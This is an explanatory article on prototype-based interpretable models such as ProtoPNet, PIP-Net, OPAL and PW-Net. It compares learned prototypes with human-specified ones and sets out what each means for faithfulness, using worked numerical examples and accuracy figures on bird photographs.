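# Learned and human-specified prototypes in interpretable models: what each gains and loses in faithfulness

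## What is a prototype-based model, and which of its parts can people set?

A prototype-based model is a machine-learning model that computes its output by comparing each new input with a small set of stored examples, called prototypes. For example, a bird classifier might label a photograph by how closely it resembles stored pictures of known species, and a driving agent might brake because the road ahead resembles a stored scene associated with braking. In both cases, a person can understand the output by looking at which prototypes the input resembles.

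Prototype-based models attract interest because ordinary neural networks are hard to interpret. These networks pass an input through many layers of arithmetic with parameters that no person chose. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that explain an already trained network from models whose design makes the decision process visible. When a network is explained after training, *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out, one can often produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of a single classification, none of them correct. Prototype-based models are meant to avoid this by making the explanation part of the calculation.

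People can choose the prototypes or let the model learn them in training, and the same is true of several other parts of the model. Which parts people set matters a good deal for whether the stated reason for a prediction is the real one.

### The computation

The model works in four steps. An encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an input into a vector (a list of numbers), produces a vector z. The model then measures the squared distance d² between z and the vector of each prototype. A formula converts every distance into a similarity score, which rises as the distance shrinks. Finally the model multiplies the scores by its output weights, the numbers that say how much each score adds to or subtracts from each class or action, and sums them. With m prototypes, the total for class k is

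w(k,1)·s(1) + w(k,2)·s(2) + … + w(k,m)·s(m)

where s(j) is the score of prototype j and w(k,j) is the weight that links it to class k. In a classifier the class with the highest total wins. In an agent the total can set an action directly, for instance how hard to steer.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. For one image, the royal beak prototype scores 8, the emperor's yellow neck patch 3, the royal's yellow crests 2, and the emperor beak and a black back with a white belly 1 each. The model multiplies each score by the prototype's weight for a class and adds the results, which anyone with the scores and weights can do by hand. The emperor total is 10 × 1 for the emperor beak, 10 × 3 for the neck patch and 7 × 1 for the black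 back, which makes 47. The royal total is 10 × 8 for the royal beak, 15 × 2 for the crests and 5 × 1 for the black back, which makes 115, so the model outputs "royal penguin".

The most common formula for the score comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, who introduced the image classifier ProtoPNet:

similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.00001, a squared distance of 4 gives a score of about 0.22, 1 gives about 0.69, 0.1 gives about 2.40, and a perfect match gives about 11.5. The curve is steep near the prototype and almost flat far away, so a near match can outweigh many vague resemblances. In one of the bird images that Chen and colleagues discuss, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of its own species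 and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. With the same ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31. Each model's encoder sets the scale of its distances, so scores from different models are not comparable.

Some models, such as Li and colleagues', use the squared distances directly in the weighted sum instead of converting them to similarities. This reverses the meaning of a weight's sign, so a negative weight means that closeness to the prototype raises the score for that class. Their prototype for the handwritten digit 0 has a weight of −25.66 towards the class 0, so an image far from this prototype is much less likely to be classified as a 0.

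### Where the design came from

Prototype methods are older than their use in neural networks. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, wanted to give specialists a short list of samples that could represent a whole data set. Every training example should have a prototype of its own class within a fixed radius and no prototype of another class within that radius, and there should be as few prototypes as possible. Choosing such prototypes is a version of set cover, the classical problem of covering a collection of points with the fewest available sets. A simple greedy algorithm solves it approximately by repeatedly adding the example that improves the coverage most. The model then gives a new item the class of its nearest prototype and uses no output weights.

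They also preferred real examples to averages because real examples are easier to understand. On handwritten digits from US mail, their prototypes were sharper and more varied than the averaged images that a standard clustering method produced. The advantage is even clearer for data such as words, since a weighted mixture of hundreds of words means very little to anyone.

In *The Bayesian Case Model*, Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) apply the idea in a probabilistic model that groups data without labels and describes each group by one actual observation and the features that matter for that group. From a collection of recipes, the model formed a chili group with "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the important features. To test whether people understood the groups, the researchers asked 24 participants to assign recipes, shown only as lists of ingredients,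 to groups. Participants were right 85.9% of the time when a prototype's ingredients described each group, and 71.3% of the time when the description was a list of top ingredients from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method for finding topics. The prototype descriptions did not show which features were important, so the advantage came from the example alone. Participants' ratings showed no significant preference for either format, which suggests that they did not notice how much better they did with examples.

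Both of these methods took the features or the distance measure as given. Li and colleagues built the first neural version, which also learns the space in which examples are compared. Their encoder compresses a 784-pixel image of a digit into 40 numbers, a decoder turns such vectors back into images, and 15 prototype vectors lie in the same space as the encoded images. Training rewards accuracy and good reconstruction, and it also rewards placing every prototype close to some training example and every training example close to some prototype. The digit model reached 99.22% accuracy on test images, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. In a second experiment, on images of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images when the researchers stopped rewarding closeness to real examples. Chen and colleagues later removed the need for a decoder by tying every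 prototype to a patch of a real training image. Prototypes have since been used in agents too. *This State Looks Like That* describes an agent that mixes its actions in proportion to the similarity between the current state and a set of learned prototypes.

### Four choices, not one

"Learned or human-specified" sounds like a single switch. There are really four.

One part people can set is which examples serve as prototypes. Training can shape the prototype vectors freely, as in the digit model, or an algorithm can select among real examples, as in Bien and Tibshirani's method. People can also pick the examples. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) does this with PW-Net, a wrapper around a trained agent that is "forced to use human-friendly prototypes in its decisions".

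People can also set what counts as similar. Bien and Tibshirani let the analyst supply the distance measure. For handwritten digits they used one that disregards the thickness and orientation of the strokes, so anyone can inspect the formula and see which features of handwriting a person judged to matter. In a neural model, the encoder determines what counts as similar, and it learns this in training. When Li and colleagues trained their model to tell the angle from which a picture shows a car, all the prototypes came out in the same average colour, because colour carries no information about angle. That was a sensible result, but nobody had specified it. If a person picks a picture of a red car facing left as the prototype for "facing left", whether redness raises the score depends on the encoder and on any transformation network, a small trained layer that some models place between encoder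 and prototype and that determines which differences count.

Either people or training can set the output weights, which link prototypes to classes. Li and colleagues note that with one prototype per class, one can fix the weights so that the model always predicts the class of the nearest prototype. They let training set the weights when the number of prototypes differs from the number of classes. One prototype that looks like a 2 then acquired strong links to the classes 7 and 8 as well, which a person would not have guessed from the picture alone.

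The number of prototypes is set by the algorithm in some models and by people in others. Bien and Tibshirani's algorithm sets the number for each class once it has a radius. Its most accurate solution kept 7 of the 1,005 examples of the digit 1 but 493 of the 1,194 zeros, since people write 0 in more varied ways than 1. The Bayesian Case Model needs the number of groups in advance, and Chen and colleagues allotted ten prototypes to each class. Adding prototypes does not always improve performance. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number in two agents. In Bipedal Walker, a simulated walking robot, the reward rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off. In the video game Pong, it rose and then fell, which they attribute to noise that builds up when the encoder works from raw pixels.

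Existing models combine these choices differently. In *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco describe PW-Net as a model in which people define the prototypes and the output weights, and training adjusts only the transformation networks. Vamshi and Yang kept that arrangement, including the manual weights, but had an algorithm choose the examples.

| Model | Which examples | What counts as similar | Output weights | How many |
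|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bien and Tibshirani | Algorithm selects real examples | People supply the distance measure | None | Algorithm, given a radius |
| Li and colleagues | Learned | Learned encoder | Learned, or fixed by people | People |
| Chen and colleagues (ProtoPNet) | Learned, then tied to real image patches | Learned encoder | People set starting values, training adjusts them | People |
| PW-Net | People | The agent's encoder plus learned transformation networks | People | People |
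| Vamshi and Yang | Algorithm selects real examples | The agent's encoder plus learned transformation networks | People | People |

PW-Net differs from Vamshi and Yang's model almost only in who picks the examples, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of that choice. Comparing PW-Net with ProtoPNet would not isolate it, because those models differ in nearly every respect.

### Three things that papers call faithfulness

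The word "faithful" covers at least three properties in this literature, and a model can have one without the others.

A model is faithful by construction if it computes its output only from the scores that it shows as its reasons. Li and colleagues mean this when they call their explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes", and Chen and colleagues make the same claim for ProtoPNet. This property comes from the architecture, so it holds whether people or training supplied the prototypes. But it holds only for the complete list of scores and weights. Soria and colleagues show what goes wrong when a model displays just its top prototype. If the royal beak in the penguin example stays at 8, but the emperor beak rises to 6 and the emperor's neck patch to 7, the top prototype and the displayed reason, "it has a royal beak", stay the same. Yet the totals are now 137 for emperor and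 115 for royal, so the model outputs "emperor penguin". With hundreds of prototypes, nobody will want to read the complete list, which makes the guarantee weaker in practice.

Fidelity measures how closely a wrapper reproduces the outputs of its black box, the original trained network. Borzillo and colleagues report that PW-Net agreed with the black box on about 89% of actions in Pong. High fidelity does not show that the two reach their outputs for the same reasons. The black box in these experiments multiplies the encoded state by a matrix of weights and does not compare it with stored scenes. The similarity scores therefore explain the wrapper's outputs, but are at most a hypothesis about how the black box reaches its own. This matters a great deal if the black box stays in control and the wrapper only explains it, but hardly at all if the wrapper drives the car, because its similarity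 scores then determine the actions.

A prototype matches human reading when what a person sees in it is what raises its score. *PIP-Net* (Nauta et al., 2023) illustrates how this can fail with a hypothetical classifier that must separate images containing a sun or a dog from images containing neither. Models such as ProtoPNet push images of the same class towards the same prototypes, so training could produce a single prototype that responds to both the sun and the dog, where a person would expect two. The model would still be faithful by construction, because the score determines the output. But if the stored picture shows a dog, a person will read "this looks like that dog" under a photograph of a sunset. The example shows only that the architecture permits this mismatch, not how often trained models have it.

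Vamshi and Yang use "faithful" in another sense, calling prototypes "semantically faithful" because each one corresponds to a real training example. This guarantees that the picture is authentic, but a prototype shown as a dog could also represent the sun.

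## How does a model learn its prototypes from data?

Most image classifiers with learned prototypes derive from ProtoPNet, which is trained in three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, the second replaces every prototype with a patch of a real training image, and the third adjusts the output weights. Chen and colleagues developed the method on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that has since become the standard test for such models. They cropped each photograph to the bird and gave the model its species, but no information about beaks, wings or other parts.

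### Patches as vectors

ProtoPNet compares parts of images rather than whole images. Its encoder turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each describing one patch of the image with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a single vector of the same length. The model computes the similarity between a prototype and all 49 patches and keeps only the highest score, so a prototype of a head can match a head anywhere in the picture. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, the model computes 2,000 such scores per photograph. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, one of that species' prototypes scored 6.499 on the head and another scored 4.392 on the wing.

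### Stage one: pulling patches towards prototypes

During the first stage the output weights stay fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 towards its own class and −0.5 towards every other class. Gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error, then changes the encoder and the prototypes to lower this sum:

classification loss + λ₁ · cluster cost + λ₂ · separation cost

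The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct species a low probability. For the other two terms, let d²(i, j) be the squared distance between prototype j and the closest patch of image i. Then

cluster cost = average over images i of [smallest d²(i, j) among prototypes of the image's own class]

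separation cost = −1 × average over images i of [smallest d²(i, j) among prototypes of all other classes]

Suppose that in a photograph of a cardinal, the smallest squared distance between any patch and a cardinal prototype is 0.3, and the smallest between any patch and another species' prototype is 0.8. The photograph contributes 0.3 to the first average and −0.8 to the second. Training can lower the loss by moving the cardinal prototype closer or the other species' prototype further away. Over thousands of photographs, patches from each species end up close to that species' prototypes.

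The fixed weights have the same effect. If part of the cardinal comes close to a jay prototype, the −0.5 weight lowers the cardinal's total, which raises the classification loss. Training therefore moves prototypes towards features that one species has and the others lack. This helps the model tell species apart, but makes it hard for two yellow species to have the same yellow feathers as a prototype.

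### Stage two: the projection step

The first stage leaves each prototype near some training patches but not exactly on any of them. The projection step moves it onto the nearest patch from its own class:

new prototype = the patch vector z, among all patches of training images of that class, with the smallest distance to the old prototype

ProtoPNet gains most in faithfulness from projection, which makes each prototype vector exactly equal to the vector of one patch in one training photograph. The explanation "this looks like that" therefore refers to the two patches whose vectors the model compared. Without projection, the model would still be faithful by construction, but its prototype vectors would belong to no image, and any picture shown beside a score would only illustrate something with a nearby vector.

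The image displayed for a prototype is still somewhat approximate. Chen and colleagues produce it by enlarging the prototype's 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and cutting out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. Only tests on trained models can show whether the visible contents of that rectangle raise the score.

Moving the prototypes could also change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it does not under certain conditions. Take an image that the model classifies correctly before projection, and suppose that every class has m prototypes. Each prototype must move only a short way relative to its distance from the image's nearest patch, and that patch must still be the nearest one afterwards. The prototypes of the correct class must also lie fairly close to the image already. Then the total for the correct class falls by at most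 Δ, and the total for any other class rises by at most Δ, where

Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how near and how short "close" and "a short way" must be. If the two highest totals were at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. With ten prototypes per class and δ = 0.5, prototypes of the wrong classes may move by up to about 18% of their distance to the nearest patch, and prototypes of the right class by up to about 22%. The winning class must also lead by at least 16.2, but the head and wing scores in the woodpecker example add up to only about 10.9. A smaller δ lowers the required lead, but never below 13.8. The theorem also assumes that prototypes have a weight of 0 towards other classes, whereas the first stage of training uses −0.5. It explains why small moves should be harmless for confident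 predictions, but it does not guarantee this for the models that people actually train.

*This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) notes that projection can lower accuracy early in training and that this effect settles later. Its rule for stopping training therefore tracks accuracy both just before projection and at projection.

### Stage three: the output weights

Finally the encoder and prototypes stay fixed while training adjusts the output weights to minimise

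classification loss + λ · (sum of |w(k, j)| over all pairs in which prototype j does not belong to class k)

The second term is a sparsity penalty. It grows with the absolute size of each weight between a prototype and a class other than its own, so those weights move from −0.5 towards 0 unless they improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Chen and colleagues wanted to discourage reasoning by elimination, in which the model assigns a bird to one species because it does not resemble another. Since only the weights change, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The three stages can also repeat in a cycle.

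### Reducing 2,000 reasons to a readable number

The complete explanation for one ProtoPNet prediction consists of 2,000 scores, many of which add little. *Diverse by Design* (2026) shows a case in which five prototypes fall on the background and others repeat the same wing pattern. Chen and colleagues themselves found that prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species usually represent background, and they remove such prototypes automatically.

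Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype. If the closest image patch lies at distance d from the prototype, the image goes right with weight exp(−d) and left with weight 1 − exp(−d). A perfect match sends the image entirely to the right, and a distance of 0.69 splits it evenly. Each leaf holds a learned probability for every species. The prediction is the average of these probabilities across all leaves, with each leaf weighted by the product of the weights along its path.

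Training needs only the classification loss, without cluster or separation loss terms. A tree with nine levels starts with 511 prototypes. After training, the researchers delete branches whose leaves give all species nearly equal probability, which leaves about 202 prototypes. They then project the prototypes onto real patches, once. Before projection, the average prototype is already 0.002 from a real patch, and accuracy stays at 82.2% afterwards.

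The tree also makes the complete list of reasons short enough to read. If the model uses only the most probable path instead of averaging all leaves, it gives the same answer on 99.9% of test images, and the list contains only about eight prototypes. For example, one path leads to "Scarlet Tanager" if the bird has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

The weak point of this design is that a tree can classify a bird by the features it lacks. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, object that a tree might call a bird a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, though many other species also lack these features. Their model, ProtoPool, returns to the weighted sum but lets species share prototypes. Each species fills up to ten slots from a common pool of 202 prototypes.

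Choosing a prototype for a slot is an all-or-nothing decision, which gradient descent cannot adjust in small steps. ProtoPool therefore starts with a soft choice. Every slot gives each prototype in the pool a probability, initially about 0.005, and training sharpens these until one is close to 1. The method, called Gumbel-Softmax, computes the probability of prototype i as

exp((q(i) + η(i))/τ) ÷ sum over all prototypes r of exp((q(r) + η(r))/τ)

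where q(i) is the learned preference for that prototype, η(i) is random noise and τ is a "temperature". If two prototypes have noisy preferences of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.88 and 0.12. A further loss term penalises overlap between the slots of one species, so that they do not all choose the same prototype.

ProtoPool also subtracts the average similarity score over all patches from the highest score, to discourage prototypes that match the background. A prototype of striped wings that peaks at 6.10 and averages 0.52 keeps a score of 5.58, whereas a prototype of sky that matches most of the picture loses nearly all of its score. The output weights start at 1 for a species' own slots and 0 for the rest, so resemblance counts only in favour of a species. Projection searches the images of all the species that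 share the prototype. Sharing prototypes reduces the number of pictures, but each picture then has to serve as a reason for several species.

### Learning prototypes before learning the classes

All three of these designs learn prototypes from class labels, which is how one prototype could come to cover both a sun and a dog. Nauta and a partly new group of colleagues designed PIP-Net to prevent this by training the prototypes first without any labels. They make two altered versions of each photograph and train the encoder to assign matching patches in the two versions to the same prototype. At each location the encoder's outputs are probabilities that sum to 1, one for each prototype. The alignment loss is

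−1 × average over locations of log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the lists of probabilities for the same patch in the two versions, and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. If both versions assign the patch to one prototype with certainty, the loss is 0. With two prototypes and probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), it is about 0.30.

This loss would also be zero if the model assigned every patch to the same prototype, so a second term penalises any prototype that doesn't appear in a batch of images. How often a prototype appears has little effect on the penalty, because some features, such as sky, are naturally more common than others.

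PIP-Net learns the species only after this step. Its output weights cannot be negative, and the loss pushes as many of them as possible to zero. The encoder offers 768 possible prototypes, of which about 495 keep a non-zero weight for at least one species, and 99.3% of all weights end up at zero. People therefore set only the maximum number of prototypes, and training determines which are used. A typical prediction involves about ten prototypes that are visibly present in the image, four of them for the predicted species. If no relevant prototype is present, every species' score is close to zero and the model can abstain.

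### Fixing the prototypes and training everything else

The newest of these designs, from August 2026, has a single stage of training. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier models train without a fixed target, because the encoder and the prototypes change at the same time. OPAL fixes the prototype vectors before training. With 200 species and five prototypes each, the encoder outputs a vector of 1,000 numbers per patch, and each prototype is one axis of that vector space. Nobody specifies what an axis should mean, so training determines which visual features produce a high value on it.

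The calculation has four steps:

1. At each location, the model converts the 1,000 values into shares that sum to 1, so a patch that counts strongly for one prototype cannot count strongly for another.
2. Each prototype keeps its highest share across all locations.
3. The model scales the resulting list of 1,000 scores to length 1.
4. It compares this list with a fixed anchor for each species, which has the value 1/√5, or about 0.447, on that species' five axes and 0 elsewhere. The nearest anchor wins.

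In effect, the output weights are fixed too, at 0.447 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for all others. The anchors favor evidence that is spread across a species' five prototypes. If the vector of their scores has length 1, five equal scores give the species a total of 1, but a single nonzero score gives it only 0.447. With the competition in the first step, the five prototypes of a species peaked at almost five different places in an image on average, compared with only about two without it.

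The simpler training reduces faithfulness because neither PIP-Net nor OPAL has a projection step. Their prototypes are encoder outputs that are not tied to any particular training patch. The highlighted region of the new image is still the location that produced the score, but the example patches from other images are illustrations collected after training, and the model never compares the new image with them. ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool do compare the new image with the patches they display.

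### Accuracy on the bird photographs

| Model | Accuracy on CUB | Prototypes | Projection step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | Yes |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | Yes |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | Yes |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 495 | No |
| Willard and colleagues' tuned ProtoPNet | 86.2% (uncropped photographs) | 253 | Yes |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 1,000 | No |

The first four rows are historical, and their progress owes less to design than it appears to. ProtoPNet's 79.2% comes from an encoder that reached 82.3% without prototypes. Across six encoders, adding prototypes changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points. ProtoTree and ProtoPool then used a larger encoder already trained on photographs of plants and animals. When Rymarczyk and colleagues gave ProtoPool the same type of encoder as ProtoPNet, it reached 80.3% with 202 prototypes, against 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with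 1,655. The shared pool therefore greatly reduced the number of prototypes but added less than a point of accuracy, and most of the rise to 85.5% came with the better encoder.

Willard and colleagues tested this suspicion by giving several variants of ProtoPNet the same computing budget for an automatic search over training settings. On all six encoders, comparing vectors by angle worked better than comparing them by squared distance. Even the first settings tried with angles beat the best settings found with distances. That change and careful tuning were enough to match or beat later designs, so some published gains probably came from the tuning. Their 86.2% is also for uncropped photographs, on which the original paper's individual models scored only 72.7% to 75.7%.

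Single prototype models now reach roughly 85% to 87%. Carretero and colleagues report 86.9% for OPAL with their best encoder, and *ProtoTTA* (2026) reports 85.4% for ProtoViT, which has a transformer encoder and 2,000 prototypes. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, scores 87.9% in *DINO-QPM* (2026) and 89.5% in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026). OPAL therefore trails this classifier by about one to three points, and the difference in encoders may explain some of that gap.

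With the same encoder, OPAL scores 85.6% and the ordinary network scores 84.2%. The comparison may slightly favor OPAL, because two larger versions of the ordinary network scored lower than the smallest one under the shared training settings, which suggests that the settings did not suit them. Still, these results give little sign that learned prototypes must reduce accuracy much.

### What learning gains

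The main advantage of learning prototypes is that the encoder and the prototypes can adjust until the comparisons separate the classes, so nobody has to know in advance which comparisons will work. The prototypes can also cover features that nobody listed, such as the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers and the feet of a gull in ProtoPNet. Nauta and colleagues suggest that some PIP-Net prototypes may represent "anything bright blue", which no list of body parts would contain.

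Learning prototypes also saves expert labour. Marking the 15 body parts annotated in CUB would take up to about 177,000 marks across all its photographs. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy with cropping alone, compared with 85.4% for an earlier model that used both cropping and part annotations. People still have to label the species and, for most of these models, draw a box around each bird.

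None of the training losses measures whether a person would recognise what a prototype means. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is a simple sum, its decisions rest only on prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two, but the losses don't ensure the third, because they reward only features that cluster by class and separate the classes. PIP-Net comes closest to including human judgement, because its designers chose alterations that leave a photograph looking much the same to people. But its loss compares two versions of the same patch, and does not measure whether different patches assigned to the same prototype look alike to people.

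A feature can satisfy these losses without having anything to do with birds. In one ProtoTree, a green leaf distinguishes the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them.

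## How do people specify prototypes, and what is still learned?

ProtoPNet and its successors learn their prototypes, whereas people choose the prototypes for PW-Net (Prototype-Wrapper Network) before training. People also set its output weights, so the model learns only its transformation networks. These networks are small, but they strongly influence what the prototypes mean.

### How PW-Net wraps an agent

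PW-Net starts with an agent that has already learned its task by trial and error. The agent's last layer computes the action as W·z + b, where z is the encoder's vector for the current state s, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of constants. PW-Net leaves the encoder unchanged and replaces the last layer with a comparison to prototypes. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* reports that this does not make agents perform worse.

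The code description in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)* lists four prototypes for an agent that plays the driving game Car Racing: "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake". Each is a state that a person picked as a clear example of that behaviour.

Every prototype has its own transformation network. If f is the encoder, S(j) the state that a person chose as prototype j, and h(j) the transformation network of that prototype, the model compares these two vectors:

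z(j) = h(j) applied to f(s)

p(j) = h(j) applied to f(S(j))

The current state and the chosen state pass through the same two networks. The model then computes similarity scores and weighted sums as ProtoPNet does, except that people set the weights. If the road ahead resembles both "left turn" and "accelerate", both scores are high and the car turns left while speeding up.

Separate transformation networks allow a different measure of similarity for each prototype. The direction of a bend is essential for steering, but the network for "brake" can discard it. But scores for different prototypes then measure different kinds of resemblance, so if "brake" and "left turn" both score 3, the road does not necessarily look equally like both pictures.

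### Training the wrapper

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, apply PW-Net's design to a solar power station and set out the training step by step:

1. People fill in the output weights.
2. The black box runs in its environment, and the researchers record the states it meets and the action it takes in each.
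3. People choose the prototypical states.
4. The wrapper computes its own action for each recorded state.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the transformation networks, and nothing else, to bring the wrapper's actions closer to those of the black box.
6. Once training ends, the model stores the prototype vectors for later use.

The fifth step also changes the prototype vectors, because each one is the output of a transformation network. But each vector still comes from the same human-chosen state, so PW-Net needs no projection step.

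The loss in this procedure measures only how well the wrapper copies the black box. Xiong and colleagues write that they want the wrapper to diverge somewhat and learn a new policy based on the human examples, but the loss does not reward divergence. The wrapper's actions differ from the black box's only where training fails to reproduce them with the given examples and weights, and nothing ensures that a person would prefer the result.

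### A worked example: charging a battery

The power station stores energy in a battery and as hydrogen. Every hour the agent receives the electricity price, the solar output, the levels of both stores and the status of the hydrogen equipment. It then sets how much to charge or discharge the battery and how hard to run the equipment that converts electricity to hydrogen or back. The operator earns money by storing energy when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive.

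A single number controls the battery, charging it when positive and discharging it when negative. Xiong and colleagues designed one prototypical state for each direction. The "charge" prototype has a low price, plenty of solar power and an empty battery. The "discharge" prototype has a high price, very little solar power and a full battery. The other two of the model's four prototypes cover the hydrogen equipment.

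The output weights are +1 for "charge" and −1 for "discharge":

battery power = 1 × s(charge) − 1 × s(discharge)

Suppose the squared distance from the current state is 0.1 to the "charge" prototype and 4 to the "discharge" prototype. The scores are about 2.40 and 0.22, so the output is 2.40 − 0.22 = 2.18 and the battery charges. If the distances were swapped, the output would be −2.18 and the battery would discharge. If the distances were equal, the scores would cancel and the battery would do nothing, even if the state closely resembled both prototypes. A separate rule limits the charging power to what the battery still has room for.

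Two scores and two weights fully explain the battery's action, and anyone can check them. A complete explanation from a ProtoPNet for birds needs 2,000 scores.

Fixing the weights means the transformation networks must do more of the fitting. If the black box charges at a power of 0.5, the wrapper can copy it only if the two scores differ by 0.5. If the squared distance to the "discharge" prototype is still 4, the squared distance to the "charge" prototype would have to be about 0.95. Training may therefore move a state away from the "charge" prototype only because the black box charged less in that state, even if a person would find the two states very similar.

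### What the person's choice fixes

Choosing a state as the "charge" prototype guarantees that the score is at its maximum when the current state is identical to it, whatever the transformation network has learned. The weight ensures that resemblance to this prototype can only push towards charging. Xiong and colleagues set the weights by hand because learned weights might link one prototype to several unwanted actions.

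But as with the picture of the red car facing left, the encoder and the transformation network determine which differences lower the score. A simplified version of the battery example shows how much the prototype alone leaves undetermined. Suppose the encoder passes on three numbers between 0 and 1, for price, solar output and battery level, so that the "charge" prototype is (0, 1, 0). At night, when electricity is cheap and the battery is half full, the encoder gives (0.1, 0, 0.5).

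- One transformation network keeps only the price and doubles it. The squared distance is 0.04 and the score is about 3.26.
- Another keeps only the solar output and doubles it. The squared distance is 4 and the score is about 0.22.

Both models show the same prototype, which the same person chose for the same reasons. In the first it means "electricity is cheap", and in the second it means "the sun is shining". If cheap electricity and sunshine usually coincide in the recorded data, both networks may copy the black box about equally well, and then the loss is no basis for choosing between them. The difference would show up when electricity is cheap at night or expensive on a sunny afternoon.

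In a real agent, nobody can read off which features matter, because the numbers in the encoder's output vector are unlabeled. In the agents that Vamshi and Yang tested, the vector usually has around 100 numbers. The encoder may also have lost the feature the person had in mind, because it learned to keep whatever helped the agent earn rewards. No transformation network can recover information that is missing from the encoder's output.

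In an extreme case, the chosen picture would explain almost nothing. The black box computes how hard to brake as a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and a transformation network could learn the same sum. The "brake" score would then measure only whether the black box would brake about as hard here as in the chosen frame. Borzillo and colleagues describe each transformation network as a single linear layer, which is enough to compute such a sum, and the code description mentions multi-layer networks, which are more flexible. The design therefore allows this problem, but this doesn't show that trained wrappers have it.

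Too few examples can also distort a prototype's meaning. Suppose the black box brakes for both bends and obstacles, but the only "brake" prototype shows a bend. Training can then reduce the loss by placing obstacles close to that prototype too. The prototype becomes inconsistent, meaning that it responds to two or more unrelated visual features, even though a person chose a clear example. A second braking prototype could help, since PW-Net allows several per action, but people would first have to find out that the black box brakes for two reasons.

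Choosing prototypes by hand still rules out some failures of learned prototypes. A prototype cannot turn out after training to be a patch of sky, and a state chosen for "charge" cannot count in favour of discharging. The person therefore decides what the model compares each state with and which action a close match supports, but only partly determines what the match means.

### When people cannot recognise the states

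A person can recognise a left turn in a frame of a driving game, but in four of the six environments that Vamshi and Yang tested, the state is a list of physical quantities. For these environments, they specified actions instead of states. They wrote an idealised action vector, with 1 or −1 for the action of interest and 0 for all the others, and used the training sample closest to it as the prototype.

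For example, a robot with three motors might have the target (1, 0, 0), which means "run only the first motor, at full power". If the robot's recorded actions include (0.9, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.7, 0.6, 0), their squared distances from the target are 0.03 and 0.45, so the state in which the robot took the first action becomes the prototype.

This gives the prototype an accurate label for its action, but people have specified only that action. The state comes from the data, and nobody has judged whether it is a good example of when to take the action. The robot may have been walking normally at that moment or about to fall over.

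Vamshi and Yang also describe a simpler substitute, the average of all states in which the same action dominates. An average may match no real state, so it gives up one of the main advantages of PW-Net. They are inconsistent about where they used each method. In one passage they write that they used averages for Humanoid Standup, in which a simulated body must get up from the ground, and for Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, but in another they write that they used idealised actions in all four environments without images. Either way, their "PW-Net" results for these four environments do not test prototypes that a person chose by looking at states.

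### Supplying the picture or the name

People can also supply only the picture that represents a prototype and let the model learn the prototype itself. PIP, which is unrelated to PIP-Net, does this when classifying time series such as motion data from a wearable sensor, which most people find hard to read. Before training, users draw a picture for each class, such as a figure climbing stairs. The model learns its prototype vectors from the recordings. At the same time, it trains a generator, a network that turns vectors into pictures, to produce the drawing for each recording's class. After training, the generator converts the prototypes into pictures. A prototype that lies between "walking" and "walking upstairs" can produce a blend of the two drawings.

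PIP's drawings are easy to recognise, but they reveal little about the comparison. The model computes the class from distances between vectors and does not use the generated picture. The drawing of a figure on stairs shows the prototype's class, but not which part of the motion data made the score high.

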